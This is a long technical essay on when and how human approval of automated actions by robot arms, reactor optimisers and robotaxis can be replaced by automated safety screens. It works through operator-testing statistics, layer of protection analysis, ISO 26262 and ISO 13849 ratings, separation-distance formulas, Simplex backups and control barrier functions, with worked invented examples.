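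Hsu and colleagues would also examine how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. In their scheme, a bank can't claim that a person approves every material action just because the software has an approve button. If the logs show that reviewers accept by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help only when uncertain. These logs are easy to collect, but they are weaker evidence than planted proposals, because a good operator will also approve quickly and refuse very little if nearly everything a planner proposes is safe.

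In a robot cell, the engineer might start with real unsafe paths from past incidents and near misses, then add others by altering safe ones. Two people who know the cell should independently confirm that each path is unsafe and note whether the normal display shows enough for the technician to tell. The test should include paths that no one could recognise as unsafe from the display, because the technician will meet them in real work, but the engineer should report those results separately.

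The planted path then appears on the monitor like any other. For that proposal, a mechanism independent of both the technician's answer and the planner must disconnect the approval button from the arm. The engineer should first check this disconnection with the arm's power off. Once the technician has answered, the system records the decision, reveals that the path was a test and shows the next real proposal. The arm should already be stopped somewhere safe, so that refusing a planted path is harmless too.

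Technicians should know that tests take place, but not when. Managers shouldn't use the results to punish individuals, or technicians will protect themselves by refusing anything doubtful. To detect this, the engineer should also record how many safe proposals technicians refuse.

In a hypothetical test, technicians catch 51 of 60 planted proposals, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 73% to 93%. If the true rate were 73%, the chance of catching 51 or more would be about 2.5%, as would the chance of catching 51 or fewer if the true rate were 93%. With ten times as many planted proposals and the same 85% result, the interval would narrow to about 82–88%. Even if technicians caught all 60, the interval would run from 94% to 100%, so a test of this size can't establish a catch rate of 99%.

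The calculation treats the 60 answers as independent. If four technicians share the test and one of them makes seven of the nine false passes, the interval is too narrow, and the average describes none of the four well.

An average can also hide a hazard that operators hardly ever see. The next table divides the same invented result by type.

| Planted hazard | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Path crosses the technician's usual place | 20 | 20 |
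| Speed too high for the load | 20 | 19 |
| Object on the bench missing from the picture | 20 | 12 |

If 80% of the real unsafe proposals involve missing objects and the other two types make up 10% each, the expected catch rate in service is 0.1 × 100% + 0.1 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67.5%. The 85% measured in the test is therefore too high for the cell. The engineer needs an estimate of the real mix, even a rough one from incident reports, before using the test result.

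Planting tests also makes unsafe proposals more common than they are in normal operation. Sixty tests spread over 20 days at 600 proposals a day means three a day, or one in 200. If the real rate is one in 10,000, the technicians would see unsafe paths about 50 times as often as before and would probably look harder. The measured catch rate is then likely to be higher than their usual one. Spreading the tests over more days reduces this effect but delays the result, so the engineer has to compromise.

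Busy periods are the hardest to test, though Cummings and Mitchell's results suggest that they matter most. Planting a false request while robotaxis are queuing for answers would keep a real car waiting longer. It is safer to simulate a busy evening, replaying recorded requests at the same pace with some unsafe ones among them. For remote agents, the recordings should include cars that stopped correctly, such as for a school bus with flashing lights, to measure how often the agents wrongly send them on.

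The engineer can keep the planted cases and later give them to an automated screen to compare it directly with the operators. A process plant's safety calculations may already include a standard credit for an operator's response, but that doesn't replace measuring the plant's own operators.

### What else operators supply

Operators also use knowledge that a catch rate doesn't measure. A control-room operator may refuse a temperature increase because a valve on that line has recently started sticking, or because a maintenance crew is working nearby. These facts may not be in any database. To find out how much the plant relies on such knowledge, an engineer can ask operators to give a short reason for every refusal over several months. If a third of the reasons involve facts that the plant doesn't record, an automated screen can't reproduce those refusals until the plant starts recording them.

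People also notice problems that nobody anticipated. A technician who walks over to approve a path may hear a bearing grinding. Planted proposals can't measure this, because test designers can only plant hazards they have already thought of. Automated checks have the same limit. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes decision algorithms as brittle, because no model can account for every relevant condition, and a recommendation can mislead people when the model omits one. The engineer can search maintenance and incident logs for problems that operators reported while they were at the approval step, and decide who will be near the machine to notice such problems once approval no longer requires someone to be there.

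A named person who approves an action can be held responsible for it. This gives operators a reason to take care, and it gives an injured person or an investigator someone to question. It can also put the blame on someone who had little chance of preventing the harm. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If automated screening replaces operator approval, the company has to decide in advance who is responsible for the unsafe actions it lets through. Hsu and colleagues' scheme requires every software agent to have a named owner who signs the claim that the agent is reliable.

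## Choosing which actions can skip approval and how reliable the screen must be

Once a company knows how long approval takes and how many unsafe proposals its operators catch, it can choose which approvals to remove. It usually has to decide this for each type of action, because the same machine can propose actions that need different treatment. For example, an optimiser that adjusts a reactor's temperature by 2 °C may also propose restarting the reactor after an emergency shutdown. The engineer has to sort the actions first, then work out how many unsafe ones the screen can be allowed to miss.

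### Sorting the actions

The engineer can ask five questions about each kind of action:

- How bad is the worst plausible harm?
- Can someone undo the action before it does lasting damage?
- Does a person have enough time and information to judge the proposal?
- Can the engineer state the danger as a rule that software can check?
- Is there a safe fallback if the screen blocks the action or can't decide?

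Severe and permanent harm is a reason to keep a person approving actions, but only if that person has time to judge them. Uber's test car in Tempe detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to read a proposal and answer it. If the harm is severe, the time is short and nobody can write a rule for the danger, neither an operator nor a screen gives adequate protection. The company then has to change the work, for example by fencing off the robot or keeping the car off that road.

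A checkable rule needs a limit and a way to measure whether the machine is within it. For example, an automated screen can check "Stay at least 50 cm from the technician" (an invented limit) if a sensor reliably detects the technician. Someone would have to define instability in terms of weight, grip or tilt before the screen could check "Don't lift anything that looks unstable."

The table applies the questions to eight actions. The answers are illustrative, and a hazard study at a particular site could change any of them.

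| Action | Worst harm | Time to judge? | Checkable rule? | Fallback | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm moves inside a locked cage | Broken parts, replaceable | Yes | Yes, distance to fixed objects | Stand still | Approve an envelope once, review a sample |
| Robot arm moves beside a technician | Serious injury, permanent | Only before it moves | Yes, distance and speed | Stop | Screen, once tested against the operator |
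| Robot arm picks up an unlabelled container | Chemical spill, partly reversible | Yes | No | Leave it | Keep approval |
| Optimiser changes a reactor by 2 °C | Lost output, reversible | Yes | Yes, range and rate | Keep the old setting | Envelope or timed veto |
| Reactor restarts after an emergency shutdown | Fire or toxic release, permanent | Yes | Partly | Stay shut down | Keep approval |
| Controller cools an overheating reactor | Explosion if cooling comes late | Often not | Yes, temperature limit | None, because waiting is the danger | Act at once, then inform the operator |
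| Car crosses a junction with dark signals | Crash, permanent | Yes, while it waits | Partly | Wait briefly, then pull over | Screen, escalate doubtful cases with a time limit |
| Car passes a stopped school bus | Child struck, permanent | Yes | Yes, if the lights are visible | Stay stopped | Wait by default, escalate only a long wait |

An operator approves a robot arm's path before the arm moves, but a technician working beside it may step into that path a second later. A screen that keeps checking during the movement can respond. Requiring approval to restart a reactor does little harm, because operators may have hours to decide and staying shut down is usually safe. Operators can also draw on knowledge that the plant doesn't record, so replacing their approval with a screen would bring little benefit.

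### Arrangements between full approval and none

An operating envelope replaces many approvals with one. For the reactor, an engineer might approve any setting between 175 and 185 °C, with changes of no more than 2 °C an hour (these limits are invented), as long as all the temperature sensors agree and nobody is doing maintenance. The screen checks each proposal against those limits and conditions.

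The envelope needs the outer range as well as the limit on each change. Without the range, the optimiser could take the reactor from 180 to 200 °C in ten steps, none of which looked unusual. The engineer also has to consider combinations, because a temperature and a pressure that are each acceptable may be dangerous together. If a condition stops holding, the advance approval has to lapse until someone restores it.

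*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that operates a chemical analyser within an envelope. A researcher approved the campaign once, including its objective, the instrument method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells (small sample containers) that the agent could use. In a separate step, the researcher switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent then chose which sample to measure next and submitted it without asking. The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted nearly eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each measurement had needed approval, someone would have had to be available throughout.

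The agent made 465 tool calls (requests to software) during the campaign, and automatic checks refused or deferred 12 of them. One refusal stopped it from submitting a sample before the researcher had switched on its permission. The other 11 prevented duplicate requests, clashes over the instrument and an overfull queue. None of the 12 involved a dangerous experiment, so they don't indicate how many dangerous proposals the checks would catch. Liu and colleagues note that the checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. They also didn't test the emergency stop.

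The campaign exposed a weakness in how people change an envelope. About 20 minutes after approving it, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 and asked for every well to be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record without approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, and the change did no harm. In a process plant, the same shortcut could replace a reviewed temperature limit with one that nobody has reviewed. A company should treat any change to an envelope as a new approval and record who made it.

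An envelope works well with a rule that escalates exceptions to a person. May Mobility's letter to Markey describes human agents who suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes, when those choices may take it outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The vehicle's software must then validate the agent's suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it if road conditions require it. The agents therefore handle only the unusual cases. How useful this is depends on what the company has approved in advance, which the letter doesn't specify.

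A timed veto is suitable when a person can judge the action quickly and reverse it later. The few experiments comparing it with approval disagree, so its design has to guard against obvious failures. Silence should count as consent only if the proposal was on a working display and an operator was logged in. The veto window also has to allow for several proposals at once. Suppose an operator needs 60 seconds to check a temperature change and has two minutes to veto it (invented figures). If five changes arrive together, the operator has only 24 seconds for each. The software should therefore start each window only when the operator is free to look, although this brings back some of the delay of waiting for approval.

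In sampled review, every action in a group goes ahead and a person examines some of them later. According to Interiano, Aurora records each remote assistance session from the moment a specialist opens the software, and reviews recordings to improve its product and policies. A company could record and review a screen's decisions in the same way.

Random sampling is slow to reveal rare faults. If a robot cell makes 600 movements a day, a technician who reviews a random 5% checks 30 of them. A fault that produces one bad movement a day would take 20 days on average to appear in the sample, and would have a 36% chance of still being missed after 20 days. Also reviewing every movement that came close to a limit would find many faults sooner. Even so, sampled review is suitable only where several weeks of undetected errors would be tolerable.

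### Layer of protection analysis

Sorting the actions identifies which ones a screen could take over, but not how reliable the screen has to be. Process plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for this kind of problem. The analyst starts with the frequency of an event that could lead to a particular accident, and multiplies it by the probability that each safeguard, or layer, fails when needed. As Chambers explains in a paper for the Hazards 30 conference, the analyst then compares the result with a target frequency, and does more work if it exceeds the target.

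The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Purdue University's rules for LOPA require each layer to be independent of the original cause and the other layers, and to reduce the risk at least tenfold. Under the same rules, analysts should not credit the operator more than once.

An operator who responds to an alarm usually counts as one layer of protection that reduces risk tenfold. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, explains that this credit, a failure probability of 0.1, means the operator responds correctly at least nine times in ten. Bridges, a process safety consultant, draws on two books from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, which allow a human response to count as a layer if it meets certain criteria. The UK safety regulator, HSE, uses the same threshold. Its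 *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm with an operator's response as a low-integrity function if it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims a larger reduction must treat the whole function, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet stricter standards.

Not all companies follow this convention. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some give alarms no credit and others allow a factor of up to 100. *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* (Logerot, 2022) questions whether companies that claim a 90% chance of success do enough to ensure it.

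For this credit, Bridges wants operators to have more than 5 minutes to respond from the control room, or more than 10 if they must work out in the plant. That time should be no more than half the time the process takes to reach the accident. Operators also need written guidance and regular practice, perhaps one drill per operator for each alarm every year. His example plant, with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses, would need 2,600 drills a year.

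Practice makes a large difference to the estimates produced by the method Bridges's firm uses. The method starts with an error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it by factors for fatigue, poor communication, infrequent practice and other problems. In one example, an operator who practises a response twice a year has an estimated failure probability of 0.079, just low enough to earn the usual credit. With one practice a year, the estimate rises to about 0.13 and the operator earns no credit. The precision of these figures is doubtful because an analyst has to judge several of the factors. Bridges prefers to measure responses in drills.

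An approval step usually doesn't meet these conditions. Bridges assigns standard decision times only to unambiguous alarms, and he excludes responses that require diagnosing a new kind of fault. An alarm tells the operator that something is wrong, but an approval request looks much the same whether the proposal is safe or not, and the technician in the robot cell spends about eight seconds on it. So an engineer shouldn't assume that an approving operator catches nine unsafe proposals in ten. The planted proposals described in the previous section give a better estimate.

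Existing calculations can also miss the value of approval. If a plant's LOPA already credits the operator for responding to a high-temperature alarm, it can't credit the same operator again for approving the optimiser's proposals. The calculated risk therefore stays the same when the company removes approval, though the real risk may rise. The engineer should recalculate with the operator's measured catch rate at the approval step before concluding that nothing is lost.

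### Setting the screen's target

Suppose an optimiser makes one hazardous proposal a year. The operator misses 1 in 10, and an interlock, an automatic device that shuts the process down at a set limit, fails 1 time in 100. All the figures in this example are invented. The expected frequency of an accident is:

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

That is one accident in 1,000 years. If the company removes the operator and adds nothing, the frequency rises tenfold:

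1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year

To restore the original 0.001, a screen must miss no more than 1 hazardous proposal in 10. This requirement may seem undemanding for software only because hazardous proposals are rare and the interlock stops most of them.

Unsafe proposals are more common in the robot cell from the previous section. At 600 proposals a day, 250 working days a year and one unsafe proposal in 10,000, the planner makes 15 unsafe proposals a year. With the same interlock and the same target of 0.001 accidents a year, the screen can miss at most 1 in 150 of them (0.001 ÷ (15 × 0.01) = 0.0067). A target catch rate is therefore incomplete without the number of unsafe proposals expected in a year.

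Replacing approval with a screen can increase the number of unsafe proposals. Without the wait for approval, the arm may make twice as many movements a day, and the planner will make about twice as many unsafe proposals. The screen's allowed miss rate would then halve to 1 in 300. The engineer should base the calculation on the workload after approval is removed, since faster work is usually the reason for removing it.

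Comparing the screen with the operators can also give a different limit from comparing it with the target accident frequency. Suppose tests show that the reactor's operators miss 3 hazardous proposals in 10 rather than 1. The plant's actual accident frequency is then 0.003 a year, three times its target, and a screen that only matched the operators would leave it there. If the operators instead miss only 1 in 50, a screen that misses 1 in 10 would meet the target but make accidents five times as frequent as they are now. Using the stricter of the two limits avoids both problems.

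If the screen escalates doubtful proposals, the target applies to the screen and the operator together. Suppose the screen blocks 70 of every 100 hazardous proposals, escalates 25 and passes 5. An operator who misses 1 in 10 of the escalated ones lets through another 2.5, for a combined miss rate of 7.5%, within the allowance of 10%. But escalated proposals are harder to judge than average, and if the operator misses 1 in 5 of them, the combined rate reaches the full 10%.

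All these calculations use the true miss rate, which nobody knows exactly. The number of tests needed to show that a screen meets its target is a separate statistical question.

### When one fault defeats two checks

The calculation so far assumes that the screen fails independently of the optimiser and the interlock, but they may share a sensor. If the reactor's thermometer reads 10 °C too low, the optimiser will propose more heat, and a screen that uses the same thermometer will treat the increase as safe.

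Suppose 5% of hazardous proposals come from a fault that also blinds the screen. It misses all of these. If it misses a fraction *m* of the rest, its overall miss rate is:

0.05 + 0.95 × *m*

To keep this at or below 0.10, *m* can be no more than 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. The screen can therefore miss only about 5% of the other hazardous proposals, compared with 10% if there were no shared fault. If the shared fault caused 10% of hazardous proposals, the screen would have to catch all the others. Above 10%, even that wouldn't meet the target, and the company would have to give the screen a separate source of evidence or keep another check.

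If the fault also disables the interlock, nothing would stop the hazardous proposal in 5% of cases. That alone gives 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 accidents a year, or one in 20 years, which is 50 times the original frequency. To stay within 0.001 a year, faults that defeat both the screen and the interlock could cause no more than 1 hazardous proposal in 1,000. Checking what the screen shares with the interlock therefore matters more than small improvements in the screen's accuracy.

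The 5% is difficult to estimate. An engineer can count how many past hazardous proposals had a cause that would also have made the screen miss the hazard. If 1 in 20 did, the best estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%, and the upper end far exceeds the whole allowance. With so few incidents, it is safer to trace what the two systems share, such as sensors, power supplies, networks, maps and software libraries, and remove as much of that overlap as possible.

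Bridges applies a strict form of this test. No single failure may disable two layers, and each layer includes everything it needs, down to the valves and pipes that connect a sensor to the process. If the plant's ordinary control system already counts as a layer, an alarm shown on that system generally can't count as another. By the same reasoning, a screen that runs on the optimiser's computer and reads its data can't count as a separate layer.

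People can be part of a shared failure too. An operator whose display shows the faulty thermometer's reading will probably approve the extra heat. Bridges also gives no credit to an operator for correcting an accident sequence that the same operator's mistake began, because the cause of the mistake, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still be present. Similarly, if one engineer sets a wrong temperature limit for the operating envelope and also programs it into the screen, the screen will enforce the wrong limit, so a second engineer should derive the limit independently.

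### When nobody can intervene

Standards for vehicles and machinery also demand more of the automation when people can do less to prevent harm, though they don't use a LOPA calculation like this one. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates each hazard by its severity, by how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and by controllability, which is how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. A hazard that could kill and that arises in a very common situation gets level B if people can easily control it, C if they normally can, and D if they hardly can or can't at all.

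Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) followed this procedure in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road safety regulator. One of the five hazards they rated was a system that steers too little, so that the car leaves its lane. They rated it B with an attentive driver, and D with an inattentive driver or at automation levels 3 to 5. Three other hazards rose from B to D in the same way. The fifth, steering too much, was already D with an attentive driver.

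They treated inattention as foreseeable because drivers had misused such systems, and they cited studies suggesting that a distracted driver may need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. A company therefore can't justify a lower level just by telling the driver to stay alert.

The standard gave no clear guidance on controllability for highly automated vehicles, so Becker and colleagues chose the most cautious rating for levels 4 and 5, where the car may have no steering wheel or pedals. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) acknowledged controversy over whether ISO 26262 suits such vehicles at all. Monkhouse (2022) later wrote that the concept of controllability needs re-examination when people and machines share control.

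The ratings of ordinary parts can also hide a driver's contribution. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, note that crediting a driver's reactions generally lowers the reliability required of a component. Without a driver, the automated system must take over duties such as pressing harder on the brakes when power assistance fails or controlling the car after a tyre bursts. A company that adds self-driving software to an existing car may not know everything the original engineers expected of the driver.

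Removing a remote agent's approval wouldn't raise these ratings for a driverless taxi. They are already at their highest because no one can take the wheel in time, and an agent who answers after several seconds can't correct a steering fault. The agent protects people by making judgements such as whether a school bus is loading children. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, so a screen could satisfy it and still get such a judgement wrong with every component working as designed. The company needs a separate target for those judgements, based on how often agents get them right.

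ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls in machinery, has a comparable factor, the possibility of avoiding harm. The standard combines this with the severity of injury and the frequency or length of exposure to set a required performance level from a to e, with e for the highest risks. SICK's *Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)* lists two ratings for the factor, P1 if avoiding the harm is possible under specific conditions and P2 if it is scarcely possible. On the standard's risk graph, changing P1 to P2 raises the required level by one, for example from d to e where people are frequently exposed to a risk of serious injury.

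The 2023 edition gives more guidance on this choice. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary from Germany's statutory accident insurer, P2 is justified if the danger arises too quickly, there is no room to get away, or people can't easily perceive the danger. Unskilled users and complicated operation count only in combination with other unfavourable factors.

In the robot cell, requiring the technician's click stops some bad paths and also alerts the technician that the arm is about to move. When an automated screen passes paths in a fraction of a second, the arm may start without warning while the technician is reaching across the bench. If that makes the danger too sudden or too hard to perceive, P1 becomes P2 and the cell's safety controls have to meet a higher level. A warning light and a slow start might preserve P1, but they would add a second or two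 to each movement. If the arm was already too fast to avoid, the correct rating was P2 even with the click.

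## Building a screen from physical limits and rules

The simplest screen compares a measurement, such as temperature, distance or speed, with a limit. A second engineer can check a rule like this on paper. Rules for moving machines need more calculation, because a safe distance depends on how quickly the machine can stop and what people nearby might do in the meantime.

### Limits and interlocks in process plants

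A limit on settings applies before an action takes effect. The reactor's operating envelope in the previous section allowed settings from 175 to 185 °C. If the optimiser proposes 187 °C, the screen can block the proposal or change it to 185 °C. Changing it keeps the plant running, but can create a combination of settings that the optimiser did not propose. Suppose the optimiser paired 187 °C with a faster feed of raw material, which the hotter reactor would use up. At 185 °C, some of that material could build up and react all at once later. After changing one setting, the screen should therefore check the whole set again or block all of it.

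An interlock acts later, on the measured state of the plant. It cuts the heat when the reactor reaches a set temperature, whether the cause is a bad proposal, an operator's typing error or a stuck valve. The engineer has to set that temperature well below the dangerous one, because the reactor keeps heating while the interlock responds. In a hypothetical reactor, damage begins at 220 °C, the temperature can rise by 4 °C a minute, the valve takes 90 seconds to cut the heat and the thermometer may read 2 °C low. The interlock must act at 220 − (4 × 1.5) − 2 = 212 °C or below. If a new catalyst doubles the heating rate, the limit should fall to 206 °C, because an interlock still set to 212 °C could act too late even when working as designed.

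Other interlocks prevent an action from starting until some condition holds. A furnace burner, for example, can't light until a fan has cleared out any leftover gas. An interlock like this can replace an operator who approved actions by going through a fixed checklist, if sensors can confirm every item on it.

Manufacturers can make the equipment very reliable. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens design for a factory emergency stop, in which a safety controller reads the stop button and two monitored switches cut the power. Its estimated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, or about one every 15,500 years of continuous operation. This estimate covers component failures but not the chance that an engineer sets the wrong limit.

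A second copy of the controller doesn't help if both copies run the same faulty software. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, identifies such faults as the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants' digital controls. The established defence is to use systems with different designs.

### Keeping a robot away from a person

A robot that works near people needs a distance limit that changes with its speed. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from a person to stop before they can reach it. The calculation assumes that the person walks towards the robot until it has stopped, at 1.6 m/s unless a sensor measures their actual speed. The table shows the required distance for an invented example, in which a robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds.

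| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Total before allowances | | 0.89 |

The engineer then adds an allowance for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and one each for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.08 m for reach and 0.02 m for each position error, which would bring the total here to 1.01 m.

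Most of the distance is what the person walks before the robot stops, so faster braking shortens it considerably. If the robot stopped in 0.1 seconds instead of 0.3, the total before allowances would fall from 0.89 m to 0.47 m. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 m, before allowances for intrusion and the person's position, for a UR10e arm set to stop within 0.1 seconds and 5 cm. But it uses a robot speed of 5 m/s, which doesn't fit those limits. An arm that braked evenly from 5 m/s over 0.1 seconds would travel 25 cm. To stop within 5 cm in that time, it would have to be moving at about 1 m/s.

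The formula comes from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for robot installations, made it binding. Where some contact is acceptable, the standard also allows power and force limiting. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that this method also caps the robot's speed so that a collision transfers no more than the permitted energy.

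At an approval step, a screen can apply the distance formula to every point of a proposed path before the arm moves, and again throughout the movement. Slowing the arm often avoids a complete stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The arm runs at full speed when both are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the outer field and stops when the person enters the inner one.

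In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a distance rule on two inexpensive computers that each analyse camera images independently. The system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to go from image to decision, and never more than 58 in 10,000 cycles, in which time a walking person covers about 9 cm. When they created a sensor fault, however, the software took two seconds to detect it, because they had chosen a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person walks 3.2 m in that time. The second computer keeps analysing images during the delay, so the danger is greatest when one fault affects both computers.

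The rule leaves out part of the person's movement. Huang and colleagues used a language model to help derive it from a machinery safety standard. The rule multiplies the highest closing speed by the signal delay, then adds 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the robot in the table, with a delay of 58 milliseconds, the result is 0.38 m. The standard calculation gives 0.78 m for the same delay, mainly because it includes the 0.48 m that the person walks while the robot brakes. The robot could therefore still hit someone even if the computers enforced the shorter distance perfectly.

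### A trusted backup for an untrusted controller

Some planners and optimisers are too complicated to prove safe. Runtime assurance lets them control a machine as long as a simpler controller can take over in time. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that needs no verification, a simple, verified backup controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

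The backup can do a simpler job than the main controller, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to the design. For example, a learned controller might steer a warehouse truck through traffic while the backup can only brake, which makes the backup far easier to verify.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose the truck is driving at 2 m/s towards the edge of a loading dock, and the backup can brake at 1 m/s² (invented figures). Stopping takes 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 m, so at 1.9 m from the edge the backup can no longer save the truck. A monitor that tests only whether the truck is safe now will therefore switch too late. If the monitor checks only every half second, the truck covers another metre between checks, so the monitor has to switch at any check that finds the truck less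 than 3 m from the edge.

Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, do this calculation for every small step of a robot arm's movement. While the arm carries out one step, the software checks the next step together with a complete stop after it. It calculates all the space a person moving at up to 2 m/s could reach before the arm has stopped. If the arm would enter that space, it skips the new step and makes the stop the software has already checked. This comes close to an automated approval step, since the software verifies every movement before the arm makes it.

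They tested the method on 28 people who collected jigsaw pieces from the base of a moving robot. For 13 of them, the robot stopped whenever they came within 37 cm of its workspace. For the other 15, it used the step-by-step check and slowed or stopped only when necessary. The median time the robot lost per trial was 36% lower with the check, at 36.2 seconds compared with 56.6. The people took about as long in both groups.

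Pereira and colleagues tracked the participants with six cameras and reflective markers on their bodies, with a total sensing delay of only 12 milliseconds. A factory would need a sensor that locates people just as reliably without markers. Verified methods of this kind can let a robot keep working while someone is about 20 cm away, provided the person's position is measured continuously, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024).

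Simplex also depends on a backup that engineers can trust. For most factory machines, cutting the power is enough because they stop harmlessly, but a walking humanoid robot would fall over. Ding and colleagues studied this problem with a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes around a 3 m by 1.5 m cell. When someone crosses a light curtain at the open side, a certified safety controller sends a stop command by radio. The robot's own software then has to bring it to a balanced standstill, and nobody has established how often that software fails.

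The certified equipment responds in about a tenth of a second. The robot needs another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, depending partly on whether it has one foot in the air. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in that time, which is more than the width of the cell. They also cut the radio link 12 times, and the robot stopped without falling each time. The slowest stop took 1.3 seconds, which would raise the distance to about 2.1 m. Twelve successes are too few to rule out a fall rate of one in ten.

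A screen that only blocks proposals has a weaker guarantee than Simplex. *ADMITBench* (2026) tests language models that advise industrial plants, and an independent evaluator decides whether each piece of advice is eligible. It cites Simplex as a precedent but states that its evaluator doesn't inherit the same formal guarantees. Blocking bad advice about a reactor leaves the old settings in place, and those may already be unsafe if the reactor is overheating.

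### Changing an action with a control barrier function

Simplex switches between two controllers, so a small problem can interrupt the machine's work completely. A control barrier function allows a screen to make a smaller correction. The engineer defines a number, *h*, that is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The screen then limits how fast *h* can fall, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero:

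rate at which *h* falls ≤ γ × *h*

The engineer chooses the constant γ (gamma), which sets how quickly the machine may approach the boundary. Of the actions that satisfy the rule, the screen selects the one closest to the proposal.

Suppose a robot arm is 1.2 m from a technician who is standing still, the minimum distance is 0.5 m and γ is 2 per second (invented figures). Then *h* is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 m, and the arm may approach at no more than 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 m/s. The screen leaves a proposed speed of 1 m/s unchanged and reduces a proposed speed of 2 m/s to 1.4 m/s. When the arm is 0.7 m away, the limit falls to 0.4 m/s.

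The rule works only if the arm can always do what the calculation requires. If γ were 5 per second, the arm could approach at 3.5 m/s from the same position. An arm that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 2.45 m to stop from that speed, and it has only 0.7 m. The technician's movement can also make the rule impossible to follow. If the technician walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s when the limit is 1.4 m/s, the arm has to retreat at 0.2 m/s. If there is a wall behind the arm, it has no permitted action left and the screen needs a fallback.

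*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) includes braking in *h*. There, *h* is the closest the arm and the person are predicted to come if the arm began a full stop, minus the required minimum distance. The prediction uses the person's measured acceleration, and the software recalculates *h* 500 times a second.

They compared two controllers based on this function with a standard speed limit, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at 1.6 m/s. With their settings, the standard limit holds the arm still if the person is within 0.49 m of it, and allows it to move at about 0.57 m/s when the person is 1 m away and 1.4 m/s at 2 m. All three controllers repeated the same pick-and-place task in simulation for 15,000 seconds, alongside the same recorded human movements.

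| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limit | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% |
| Barrier function, slows down and stays near the path | 789 | 92.91% |

The standard limit slowed the arm to 15% of its planned speed on average, compared with 81% for the last controller. Much of that difference comes from false blocks, since the standard limit slows the arm for a worst-case approach that the person often isn't making. But the arm missed some points in its task under the faster controllers, which could mean leaving a part behind in a real pick-and-place job. The arm that was free to leave its path also swung into the person's workspace, so a screen that changes a path has to check the new one for other hazards.

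The recorded person couldn't react to the arm, which may exaggerate the gain. One participant in Pereira and colleagues' experiment described taking pieces from the side the robot was moving away from.

Even on a fast desktop processor, Parma and colleagues' software failed to find an answer within its 2-millisecond limit in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time, the arm repeated its previous command. One repeat lasts only 2 milliseconds, but an engineer would need to know whether failures come in clusters, particularly when a person is close.

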